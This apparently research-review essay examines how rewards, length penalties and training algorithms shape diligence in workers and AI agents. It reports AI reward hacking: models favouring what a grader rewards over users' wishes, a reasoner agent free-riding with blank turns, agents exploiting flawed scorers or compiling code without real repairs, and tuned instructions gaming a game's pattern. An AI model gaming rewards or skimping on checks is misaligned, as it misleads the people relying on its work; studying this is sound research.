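Both of these later models predict more harm when people overrate the AI than when they underrate it. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes that a fairly unreliable AI makes a tenth as many mistakes as it does saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the overconfidence wastes 33.5 minutes once the missed mistakes are counted. Underrating the AI by the same factor wastes only about seven. Qi and Wang find that overrating the AI can make total output fall as it improves, whereas underrating it only slows the gains. But the recruiters knew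 how accurate their AI was, and they overrode the better one too often for overconfidence to explain their results convincingly.

### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose to restore the incentive by planting mistakes. On a random fraction $\rho$ of tasks, the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer and pays a bonus $b$ if the worker corrects it. The employer already knows the right answer to these tasks. For a worker who cares only about average pay, the best effort now satisfies

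$$\rho\,b\,q'(e) = c'(e).$$

With the same cost and detection functions as before, if the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10 for each one caught, the worker catches half of all errors, however accurate the AI is. The bonus costs the employer an average of 0.25 per task. If the AI's error rate is 1%, getting the same effort by paying for accuracy would cost almost 50 per task.

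If the employer adds tasks with known AI mistakes, the worker sees mistakes as often as with a weaker AI, and the employer still gets the benefit of a better AI on ordinary tasks. This is more attractive than using a weaker AI, whose mistakes nobody has identified in advance. But the employer needs to either control what the AI shows the worker or have a supply of tasks on which the AI fails.

Workers must also be unable to recognise a planted error without checking for it. If they can partly tell tasks with planted errors from ordinary ones, they put less effort into the ordinary ones, and if they can always tell, they have no reason to check ordinary tasks at all. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made in the past, which look the same as new ones. Invented mistakes are easier to produce in large numbers but may look unnatural.

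Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on data from an American post-election survey and on protein data, combining it with a method for choosing which items people should label. They needed about 80% less money in one case and 70% less in the other to reach the same statistical precision as standard methods. On the survey data, the scheme still did better than those methods when workers responded to the bonus only 25% to 75% as strongly as its design assumed. But the workers were simulated and chose their effort by formula, so the savings show what the scheme could achieve if people respond to bonuses broadly as the theory predicts.

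### How people respond to pay and to AI mistakes

The later experiments below test parts of this theory, but none repeats Dell'Acqua's comparison of people who knew whether they were working with better or worse AI.

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people to identify objects in distorted photographs, with five minutes for up to 30 pictures. Participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level for each picture, and could accept that answer or choose their own. Those who earned 6p for every correct answer accepted the AI's answer about half the time without trying the picture themselves. Another group earned 3p for every correct answer, plus another 3p if they had chosen it themselves, and accepted the AI's answer 13% of the time. A further group could earn a 6p bonus for choosing correctly, but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low.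 They accepted its answer 20% of the time.

People therefore relied on the AI much less when independent work paid more, but they didn't get much better at catching mistakes. Their accuracy barely changed, at 64.3% with no bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant, but differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people would normally be well within chance. Some participants also admitted that when they already agreed with the AI, they chose the answer themselves just to collect the bonus.

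In a larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people review suggested carbon-emission figures taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong figures, as the theory predicts when catching an error takes more work. Contrary to the theory, a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance best, and sceptics caught errors more reliably.

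Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant they could consult, and secretly varied whether its answers were right. People were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback changed how well they did overall, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate, so paying for accuracy isn't enough to make people catch an AI's mistakes. Participants didn't know how reliable the assistant was, so the experiment can't show whether they would have checked a better one less.

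Experts can miss errors too. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied researchers checking the results of published papers. Those with AI assistance had no measurable advantage and detected fewer major errors. They may have checked less carefully, or the AI may have directed their attention to the wrong places.

There is also evidence that people reject good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI was 85% accurate, but a treatment designed to make them care about their image led them to follow its advice 4.5 percentage points less often. When participants ignored the AI, they did more work, and their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. Participants who spent longer on a decision tended to be less accurate.

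## How pass-fail training can make effort costly

In the models of students and recruiters, effort is always a burden to the person making it. A language model doesn't get tired, and a pass-fail reward is no higher if the model stops early. It should therefore keep checking as long as that could raise its chance of passing, however good its tools are. After that, it has no reason to prefer less work to more.

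A better tool gives an agent a reason to be less diligent only if something penalizes effort, but even a tiny penalty can be enough. Once a tool has raised the chance of passing to 99%, further checking can add at most one percentage point, and a small penalty outweighs that. Developers sometimes impose such a penalty on purpose. Other penalties come from limits on how long a run may last or from the learning algorithm itself.

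### Penalties on length

Long answers are slow and expensive to generate, so many developers reward short ones. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. A right answer added 0.9 to the reward. A further term depended on the length of the reasoning, counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes):

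$$0.15 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{tokens}}{256}\right).$$

Every extra 100 tokens reduced the model's reward by about 0.06. Ignoring the rest of the reward, those tokens were worth writing only if they raised the chance of a right answer by at least 6.5 percentage points.

Suppose an agent trained on the same terms can use 100 tokens on a check that finds and corrects any mistake in a tool's output. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the check adds 0.09 to the expected reward, and using the tokens subtracts 0.06. If a better tool is wrong 5% of the time, the check adds only 0.045, so the agent gets a higher expected reward by skipping it.

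Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compare the penalties that different developers use. Some push every answer towards a target length, and others depend on how an answer compares with other attempts at the same problem. Several apply only to right answers, so the model can't earn a better reward by failing quickly. The drawback is that they penalize only successful runs, including those that are long because the model checked its work.

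One of these penalties lowered the reward for a correct answer more the longer it was compared with the other attempts. On hard competition problems, answers became about a fifth shorter and accuracy barely changed, at 41.3% with the penalty and 41.0% without it. The model shortened its answers most, and far too much, on an easier set of problems that it usually solved. The average answer there fell from 5,788 tokens to 1,265, and accuracy dropped from 87.2% to 60.5%.

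### Limits on tokens and tool calls

When an agent has a limit on tokens, steps or tool calls, extra effort can make it reach the limit and lose a reward it was about to earn. Suppose an agent's answers are right 80% of the time and it finishes within the limit 95% of the time, so it earns the reward on 76% of tasks. If an extra check raised its accuracy to 90% but made it finish in time on only 80% of tasks, it would earn the reward on 72%.

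Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, measured the effect of a token limit alone. They took a small reasoning model, originally trained with up to 24,000 tokens per answer, and trained it further on mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. On five mathematics benchmarks, average answer length fell from 5,118 tokens to 3,775. Under the same limit, two methods designed to shorten reasoning reduced it less, to 4,127 and 4,004 tokens.

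Average accuracy rose slightly, from 52.4% to 53.6%. Some of this gain may come from the benchmarks cutting answers off at 8,000 tokens, which put the original, wordier model at a disadvantage. The researchers picked the version behind these figures for its balance of accuracy and length, and accuracy became unstable and declined as training continued.

The researchers suspect that the limit penalized good reasoning. When they took correct answers of up to 8,000 tokens and cut them off at 4,000, about 29% no longer counted as correct, mostly because they had lost only the final answer or the last steps. Their fix includes giving no credit to the 30% of steps in a correct answer that the model was least confident about. It raised accuracy to 54.5% and shortened answers to 3,407 tokens. But the researchers list repeated verification as an example of a step that deserves no credit, so the fix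 may also train away some useful checking.

A length penalty reduces the reward for a check by the same amount whether it comes early or late in a run, while a limit discourages the check only when the agent might reach the limit. If a better search tool gets a coding agent to a working patch in half the steps, the agent has more room to test the patch. A limit that discourages checking when tools are poor can therefore stop mattering when they improve.

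### Biases in the learning algorithm

Some training algorithms favour short successes even when the reward doesn't depend on length. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict, after every token, how much reward the attempt will earn. When the prediction changes, PPO gives credit to the preceding tokens. A setting called λ, often 0.95, controls how quickly that credit shrinks for tokens further back.

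Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this implies for length. Suppose the prediction hardly changes until the end of an attempt, when the actual reward differs from it by $R$. The last token gets credit $R$, the one before gets $\lambda R$, the one before that $\lambda^2 R$, and so on. PPO averages the credit over all $T$ tokens, which gives

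$$\frac{R}{T}\left(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{T-1}\right) \approx \frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

With λ at 0.95 and $R$ at 1, a success of 1,000 tokens gets an average credit of 0.02, and one of 4,000 tokens gets 0.005. Failures of the same lengths, with $R$ at −1, get −0.02 and −0.005. Training therefore reinforces short successes most strongly and discourages long failures least. If λ is 1, credit doesn't fade, so the average is $R$ at any length, but prediction errors add up over the attempt and make training much noisier.

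The theorem is harder to apply to long answers. It allows for small changes in the prediction from one token to the next, but their possible effect doesn't shrink as the answer gets longer, while the effect of the final reward does. To guarantee the result for an answer of 5,000 tokens, each change would have to be less than a five-thousandth of $R$. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the bias can exist even when that condition isn't met, but the evidence for it then has to come from experiments.

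Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with PPO on four problems that it never solved, and its answers grew longer although the reward never changed. They then trained two models on eight problems that the models could solve, and their answers became 54% and 40% shorter on average across four benchmarks. The researchers describe accuracy as preserved, and average accuracy did rise slightly, but the whole gain came from a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy fell by one to three percentage points on all three mathematics benchmarks for both models.

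Many of the other training runs in this section used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no second network. GRPO takes several attempts at the same task, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in an attempt then gets the resulting number, called the advantage. If $k$ of $N$ attempts pass, the advantages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}} \ \text{ for a pass} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}} \ \text{ for a failure.}$$

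When two of four attempts pass, for example, each pass gets +1 and each failure −1. The standard version of GRPO then divides this score by the number of tokens in the attempt. Each token of a 1,000-token pass therefore gets +0.001, four times as much as each token of a 4,000-token pass. Likewise, each token of a long failure gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short one.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this arithmetic is the main reason answers grow longer in training. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had attributed the longer answers to the model learning to reflect on and check its work. If Samineni and colleagues are right, a model that writes more as training goes on hasn't necessarily become more diligent.

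Fatemi and colleagues think that dividing by length is too simple an explanation, because a longer answer also has more tokens to add up. But they also find, in their own analysis of GRPO, that training usually reinforces a shorter pass more strongly than a longer one. A pass makes the model more likely to stop where it did, and a failure makes it less likely to.

With either algorithm, whether training favours shorter or longer runs depends on how often the model succeeds. A better tool turns failures into successes, so if the agent has it during training, the balance should shift towards shorter runs without anyone asking for them. Fatemi and colleagues found that answers shortened as accuracy improved on three problem sets of different difficulty, under both PPO and GRPO. This fits the prediction, although their models had no tools.

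### When every attempt passes

When every attempt in a group passes, the advantages are all 0. The table shows four hypothetical patches for the same bug that all pass every test. They differ in length and in how many of ten further, untested cases they handle correctly. The graded reward in the last column increases with each of those cases a patch handles correctly.

| Patch | Tokens | Untested cases handled | Advantage, pass-fail | Advantage, pass-fail with length penalty | Advantage, graded |
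|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2 | 0 | +1.34 | −1.45 |
| B | 2,000 | 5 | 0 | +0.45 | −0.29 |
| C | 3,000 | 7 | 0 | −0.45 | +0.48 |
| D | 4,000 | 9 | 0 | −1.34 | +1.26 |

If the developer adds a length penalty to the pass-fail reward, the agent learns to prefer the shortest patch, which here is also the worst. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. A penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens therefore gives the same advantages as one of 0.1. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a length penalty cut accuracy on easier problems to 60.5%, and a much weaker version still cut it to 76.0%, perhaps partly because of this rescaling.

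Li and colleagues propose multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length instead of subtracting a penalty. A failure then gets 0 at any length, so the model gains nothing by failing quickly. But when every attempt passes, only the length factor differs, and patch A still gets the higher reward. On the easier problems, their method produced answers that were 58% shorter than those from standard training and slightly more accurate, at 88.7%, so much of what it removed was probably waste. We can't tell from the accuracy figure whether the model checked its shorter answers less thoroughly.

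GRPO training often includes another penalty, which keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. When all attempts earn the same reward, only this penalty still influences training. Fatemi and colleagues saw training stall once a model solved all eight of its problems. When they gave a model four problems it could never solve, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suspect that short answers incur a smaller drift penalty. If so, training discouraged effort even though all attempts earned the same reward.

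As tools improve, an agent should have more groups in which every attempt passes, and more of its training signal will come from penalties on length or drift. Developers can counter this by making the tasks or the criteria harder. Yu and colleagues had a stronger model write criteria for judging the reasoning. They dropped any criterion on which all attempts got the same verdict and added new ones based on how the attempts differed. New criteria made up about 35% of those in use early in training and about 60% by the end. Similarly, the school authority in Costrell's model raises the pass mark when students get more help.

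### Why reasoning vanished in one run and swelled in others

For comparison, Yu and colleagues also trained their audio model with plain GRPO, rewarding only right answers and the required format, without the length penalty or the criteria for reasoning. After a short plateau, the model's answers shrank steadily to almost nothing by the end of the 400 training steps, leaving almost no reasoning. Accuracy still improved on all three benchmarks, from 65.2% to 75.2% on one of them.

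Rewarding the reasoning had the opposite effect. With the evolving criteria and no length penalty, answers grew without limit, since longer reasoning could satisfy more criteria. Accuracy on the same benchmark reached 77.2%, and adding the length penalty raised it to 78.0% and kept the length steady. The extra reasoning seems to have helped, but the comparison can't isolate its effect, because the criteria also gave the model information about which sounds to listen for, which came from a stronger model that had heard the recordings.

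Li and colleagues describe the opposite problem with ordinary pass-fail training, which they call length inflation. Models write far more than they need to, for a slightly better chance of a right answer. On the hard competition problems, answers averaged 12,885 tokens after standard GRPO training. Training with the multiplied reward cut this to 8,760 tokens and raised accuracy from 41.0% to 44.0%, so nearly a third of the writing had been unnecessary.

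A reward that depends only on passing could produce either outcome. On a hard mathematics problem, long reasoning can turn a failure into a success, and the reward then reinforces the reasoning along with any padding. But long reasoning may help little when the task is to recognise a sound and choose among a few options. The audio model was also right more than half the time before training, which should have strengthened the bias towards short successes. The mathematics models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. Yu and colleagues also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and no experiment has changed these conditions one at a time.

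### Partial credit and higher pass marks

If pass-fail rewards encourage low effort, partial credit might help. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a reward given only for passing every test with one equal to the share of tests passed. They trained three models on about 3,500 programming problems, with 16 attempts at each problem and all other settings the same. They repeated the comparison on one model with a second algorithm.

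| Model and algorithm | Solved in one try, pass-fail | Solved in one try, share of tests | Solved within 16 tries, pass-fail | Solved within 16 tries, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

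Partial credit sped up learning at first in the main GRPO run but never led to a clearly better model. The researchers think this happened because the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A crude brute-force program may pass most of the tests, while a nearly correct one may fail many because of a small mistake. As a result, the training updates partly cancel out.

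The share of tests passed still measures only progress towards the pass mark. Graded rewards also increase with quality above that mark, so the experiment isn't evidence against them.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, ran a similar comparison with an agent for repairing code that won't compile. One version earned 1 for a correct repair, 0.5 for code that compiled but didn't fix the problem properly, and 0 otherwise. The other earned 1 for a correct repair and 0 otherwise. Both started from the same partly trained model.

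On 400 test tasks, the agent trained with partial credit made correct repairs in 48.0% and the pass-fail agent in 47.5%, a difference of two tasks. The pass-fail agent took longer, and in training it ran out of steps more often, so it worked more rather than less. But it doesn't seem to have worked more carefully, since a smaller share of its code compiled. With only one run of each kind, the differences could also be chance.

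A third version earned the full reward as soon as the code compiled, whether or not the repair was correct. Its compile rate rose sharply and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stagnated. The researchers conclude that it had learned shortcuts that made the code compile without repairing anything.

They got better results by asking a strong model to score the individual steps of each run that compiled. The model gave low scores for rereading a file and high scores for compiling the code to test a change. The scores changed how credit was divided among a run's steps, but not the reward for the run. Accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, and the average run fell from 23.5 steps to 17.0. Runs got shorter even though training gave extra weight to a form of checking, so a shorter run shouldn't be assumed to be careless.

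Raising the pass mark is another option. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of the same model to write programs that had to pass every test up to a certain input size. A slow program could pass if the limit was low, but with no limit, the program had to be efficient enough for the largest inputs. They then evaluated all the copies on a full set of tests.

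Models trained with low limits ran out of time or memory more often. Those trained with strict tests did so less often but gave more wrong answers, so on hard problems the share solved hardly changed. The pattern held for models that only reasoned, models with a Python tool and agents working in a terminal. It suggests that pass-fail training can push a model to meet a higher standard, but that near the edge of its ability the model does worse at something else. The experiment held each model's tools fixed, so it doesn't show whether a better tool would have let the models trained with strict tests run out of time or memory less often without giving more wrong answers.

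### Learning to please the grader

These pressures act within a single training run, but they would be more worrying if they gave models a general habit of doing only what a grader is likely to notice. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often chose the behavior the grader favored.

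A model that has learned to please its grader has little reason to make checks it expects the grader to ignore, even if its users would value them. It would have good reason to be thorough if it believed the grader cared about that. The experiment tested whose wishes the models followed, but it didn't measure how carefully they worked or whether better tools changed that.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Relying on tools and skipping checks could be one such strategy if most training tasks came with reliable tools and a penalty for length, but so could careful checking if enough tasks penalised the mistakes it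 catches. This prediction doesn't show which is more likely.

The model that Wang and colleagues trained under a 4,000-token limit is a small-scale example of a habit carrying over to other subjects. They trained it only on mathematics, but its answers to graduate-level science questions became 69% shorter, and accuracy on them fell from 35.7% to 32.5%. On a broad test of general knowledge, its answers became about a third shorter and accuracy rose from 48.0% to 48.7%.

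## AI agents that leave the work to a partner

When an agent's tool is another language model, that model may be able to do the whole task. In training, the two often earn a single reward for the final answer, so each gets credit for the other's work. In teams trained this way, one agent may do almost nothing and still get as much credit as the rest. Economists call this kind of behavior free-riding, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists it as a recurring failure. The opposite failure occurs when the agent in charge launches helpers that do no useful work.

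Training can teach an agent to free-ride by reinforcing runs in which it did little, even if nobody has told it about rewards or effort. A model can also free-ride without further training if its instructions describe a task in which it would lose more by working than it would gain.

### Blank answers in a two-agent team

ReMA, a 2025 method from Wan and colleagues, splits a mathematics problem between two agents. A planner breaks the problem into steps and reviews progress, and a reasoner carries out the calculations. Both are the same model with different instructions, and they take turns until the planner marks the problem as finished. Training rewards only the final answer and gives every turn the same credit, whichever agent took it.

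Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the trained reasoner often left its turns blank or repeated what the planner had written. One problem asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank, the planner marked the problem as finished, and the reasoner submitted 2,520. The right answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The blank turn looks like lost diligence as well as saved effort, because a reasoner that had counted the letters itself could have caught the mistake.

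To measure how much each agent contributed, the researchers stopped the model from attending to one step of the conversation while it predicted the next. They measured the difference between its predictions with and without that step using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If hiding a step barely changes the predictions, the step had little influence. A blank response has almost no influence, but a careful check that only confirms the planner's result might also have little, so low influence doesn't prove that an agent was careless.

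Both agents had substantial influence before ReMA training. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, went from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems that could easily be chance. The researchers also told the trained reasoner never to return a blank and the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner. These instructions narrowed the gap in influence but didn't close it, and accuracy was 75.6%.

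### Why training favoured the blanks

Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of the training algorithm. ReMA uses a version of GRPO that divides the credit for a conversation by its number of rounds, $T$, much as standard GRPO divides it by the number of tokens. For two conversations that begin the same way and both reach the right answer,

$$\frac{\text{update from a round of the short conversation}}{\text{update from a round of the long conversation}} = \frac{T_{\text{long}}}{T_{\text{short}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa},$$

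where $\kappa$ is the size of the long conversation's update relative to the short one's before the division. Training pushes harder towards the short conversation unless $\kappa$ is at least $T_{\text{long}}/T_{\text{short}}$. Here the bias towards short successes discourages agents from talking to each other.

The researchers write that training also penalises the shorter of two failures less. Their formula implies that it penalises the shorter one more, as standard GRPO does. The formula doesn't show whether the effect on successes or on failures is larger.

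It also doesn't explain why the reasoner was the one to fall idle. A conversation would be just as short if the planner gave one instruction and the reasoner did everything else. Short conversations were linked to laziness because, in the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied turns had fewer rounds on average than the others. The shared reward probably matters too. When the planner gets the answer right alone, the reasoner's blank turn earns the same credit as the planner's calculation, so nothing in the reward favours dividing the work.

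### Rewarding agents for having an influence

The researchers' remedy, Dr. MAMR, no longer divides by the number of rounds. It also adds a small reward for influence, based on how much removing a step changes the probability of the next one. It averages this estimate over similar steps from other attempts to make it less dependent on wording. The reasoner can also discard its earlier work and start again, and it earns a reward if doing so makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

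The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

| Model | One agent, trained with GRPO | Two agents, untrained | Two agents, ReMA | Two agents, Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7% | 30.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7B | 55.1% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14B | 58.1% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

ReMA training improved the two-agent teams, even though the 7B model's reasoner contributed less and less. But a single trained agent did better than the ReMA team at every size, so the second agent brought no visible benefit. Laziness may not be the only reason the teams did worse, because language models also tend to do worse when they receive a task in pieces.

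With Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence grew during training and accuracy passed that of the single agent. The growth in influence is weak evidence of better teamwork, since the training rewarded influence directly. Dr. MAMR also learned from extra examples of agents recovering from a bad start. When the researchers restored the division by rounds, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 7.5 points on four benchmarks, and removing the influence reward lowered it by 1.8 to 10 points. These tests suggest that both changes raise accuracy, but they didn't measure whether the reasoner went back to leaving blanks.

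The researchers also tried a more obvious remedy, having a separate model score the quality of every turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents exploiting flaws in the scoring.

### Paying to help someone else

ReMA did not penalize its agents for effort. Economists, by contrast, have long studied moral hazard, which arises when someone bears the burden of an effort that others can't observe. In 1982 Bengt Holmström applied the idea to teams. If a member receives a share $\alpha$ of what the team produces, extra effort earns that member only $\alpha$ times what it adds. The member may therefore not make the effort, even when its value to the team exceeds its burden on the member.

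*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this into a game for two agents. Each must choose from a list of options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can look up its partner's unsafe option but not its own. It loses 0.10 for the look-up and gives up an easy question worth 0.35, for a total loss of 0.45. It can then post an anonymous warning. Each agent earns 0.15 for choosing its own best safe option and another 0.50 if both agents do so. The 0.50 works like a pass-fail reward for the team.

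To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always made the look-up and posted the warning. The agent's own choice was then right whatever it did, but the team succeeded only if the agent made its look-up too. Malenfant varied the look-up's direct cost, $k$, and the agent's share, $\alpha$, of a team reward worth 1 in total. A look-up changes the agent's own payoff by

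$$\alpha - 0.35 - k,$$

so a self-interested agent should make it whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $0.35 + k$. When $k$ is 0.10, the boundary is a share of 0.45. Below the boundary the look-up still benefits the team, because it adds 1 to the total and costs 0.45.

Five models each made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of cost and share. The prompt stated the payoffs, which were not used to train the models. The table shows how often each model made the look-up when its own payoff would fall by 0.05, stay the same or rise by 0.05. The last column covers every combination in which a look-up would have lowered the model's own payoff.

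| Model | Payoff falls by 0.05 | No change | Payoff rises by 0.05 | All cases with a lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron followed the predicted boundary closely. Opus also switched near it, but often made the look-up when its own loss was larger. Muse responded to its share but never fell below 50%, and Fable hardly responded. When Malenfant asked which action paid more, every model was right at least 99.7% of the time, so the generous ones hadn't misread the payoffs. They often said they put the partner's safety above a small private gain. Malenfant had asked them to include a check on payoffs and one on safety or format, which may have encouraged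 that answer.

### Whether the partner can be relied on

These results don't reliably predict behavior in the full game, where the model played both agents. With a look-up cost of 0.10 and equal shares, Fable always made the look-up with the scripted partner but did so only 26.7% of the time in the full game. Sol, by contrast, never made the look-up with the scripted partner at a cost of 0.20 but did so 77.8% of the time in the full game, as one might expect from an agent that cared about the pair's total.

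Fable's caution makes some sense. When the look-up takes 0.10 off an agent's payoff, each agent earns 0.55 if both make it and 0.35 if neither does, but an agent that makes it alone loses 0.10. A self-interested agent should make the look-up only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will. In a group of ten, it would have to be almost 99% sure that each of the others will. Opus made the look-up 90.0% of the time in pairs but 14.7% in groups of ten, where Sol made it 96.0% of the time.

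In this game, a more reliable partner gives an agent reason to work harder, because the team needs both agents' effort. In ReMA, either agent can do the calculation alone, so a better partner leaves less for the other to add. The partner in the game is like a tool that multiplies effort, and the one in ReMA is like a tool that adds to it. Neither experiment varied the partner's ability. The comparison with the scripted partner comes closest, but the scripted version also spelled out the result of each action.

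### Instructions tuned for a high score

Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions so that the models scored higher in the full game. This method doesn't change the models' weights, but like training, it keeps whatever earns a high score. Muse's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its look-ups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The rewritten instructions relied on a pattern in the original game, where the unsafe option was always the most valuable one. An agent could therefore avoid it without a look-up and also take the easy 0.35. This earned up to 1.00 per agent, compared with 0.55 for doing the look-ups. Muse's success rate with the new instructions fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between value and safety, and to zero when the least valuable option was the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of those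 games, respectively.

Three separate attempts to tune Opus's instructions each reached a 100% success rate in the original game. Opus did the look-up every time with one set of instructions and almost never with the other two, so the success rate did not show which agents had stopped gathering evidence.

Malenfant then designed a method that credits a look-up only if it improves the result, and tested candidate instructions on games that looked identical but differed in which options were unsafe. With these instructions, Muse and Opus made every look-up and succeeded in all three versions of the game. The restored effort was not always useful, since none of Opus's look-ups improved the result when the least valuable option was unsafe.

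### Choosing a model and a token budget together

An agent may also be able to choose which model does the work. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, consider an agent that receives a share $\alpha$ of the value of its answers and pays for the tokens. A model's accuracy with $x$ tokens is

$$q(x) = M\left(1 - e^{-r(x-b)}\right),$$

where $M$ is the highest accuracy it can reach, $r$ is how quickly it gets there and $b$ is the number of tokens it needs before it can answer anything. If a token costs $c$, the agent does best with

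$$x = b + \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{\alpha M r}{c}.$$

A larger share therefore justifies more tokens for a given model, and it can also justify switching to a better model. The table applies the formula to two Llama models on mathematics problems, using the values that Sreenivas and Larson fitted. They set the larger model's price per token at four times the smaller one's.

| Agent's share | Better choice | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
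|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1B model | 580 | 45% |
| Just under 37% | 1B model | 695 | 47% |
| Just over 37% | 3B model | 592 | 70% |
| 100% | 3B model | 804 | 78% |

At the switch, the agent uses about 15% fewer tokens, but it spends more than three times as much and gets far better answers. Counting only tokens would make it look as if a slightly larger share had made the agent work less.

A simple trial-and-error learning algorithm switched models at a share of about 41%, close to the prediction. Sreenivas and Larson also let three larger language models make the choice, with the prices and the last 20 results in the prompt. All three chose the better model more often as their share rose, but they bought too few tokens to maximize their earnings.

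## Mathematics with a code interpreter

A code interpreter runs the Python programs that a model writes and returns their output. It is far better than a language model at some mathematical work, such as long calculations and searches through thousands of cases, but it can't show that those were the only cases that mattered. A model loses nothing by using the interpreter for calculations, but if it also leaves out the argument that connects them to the answer, it has become less diligent, even when the answer is right.

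Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this problem "tool-induced myopia". In one of their examples, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that splits into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash called the smallest number $n$ and began with algebra. It took $(n+4)(n+5)$ as the product on its own and tried the three ways of pairing the other four numbers. Only one gave a whole number:

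$$n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2) = (n+4)(n+5), \quad\text{so}\quad n^2 - 3n - 18 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad n = 6.$$

The numbers from 6 to 11 work, since 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. That left 42 other equations, and Gemini wrote a script to try every pairing for each $n$ up to some limit. The script found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. Gemini concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

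The answer is right, but a search that stops at a limit can't rule out solutions beyond it. Gemini already had the algebra to rule them out. The left side of its equation is the smallest sum that any two pairs can give, and the right side is the largest product. When $n$ is above 6, the smallest sum exceeds the largest product, so no pairing can work. A script that checks $n$ from 1 to 6 then completes the proof.

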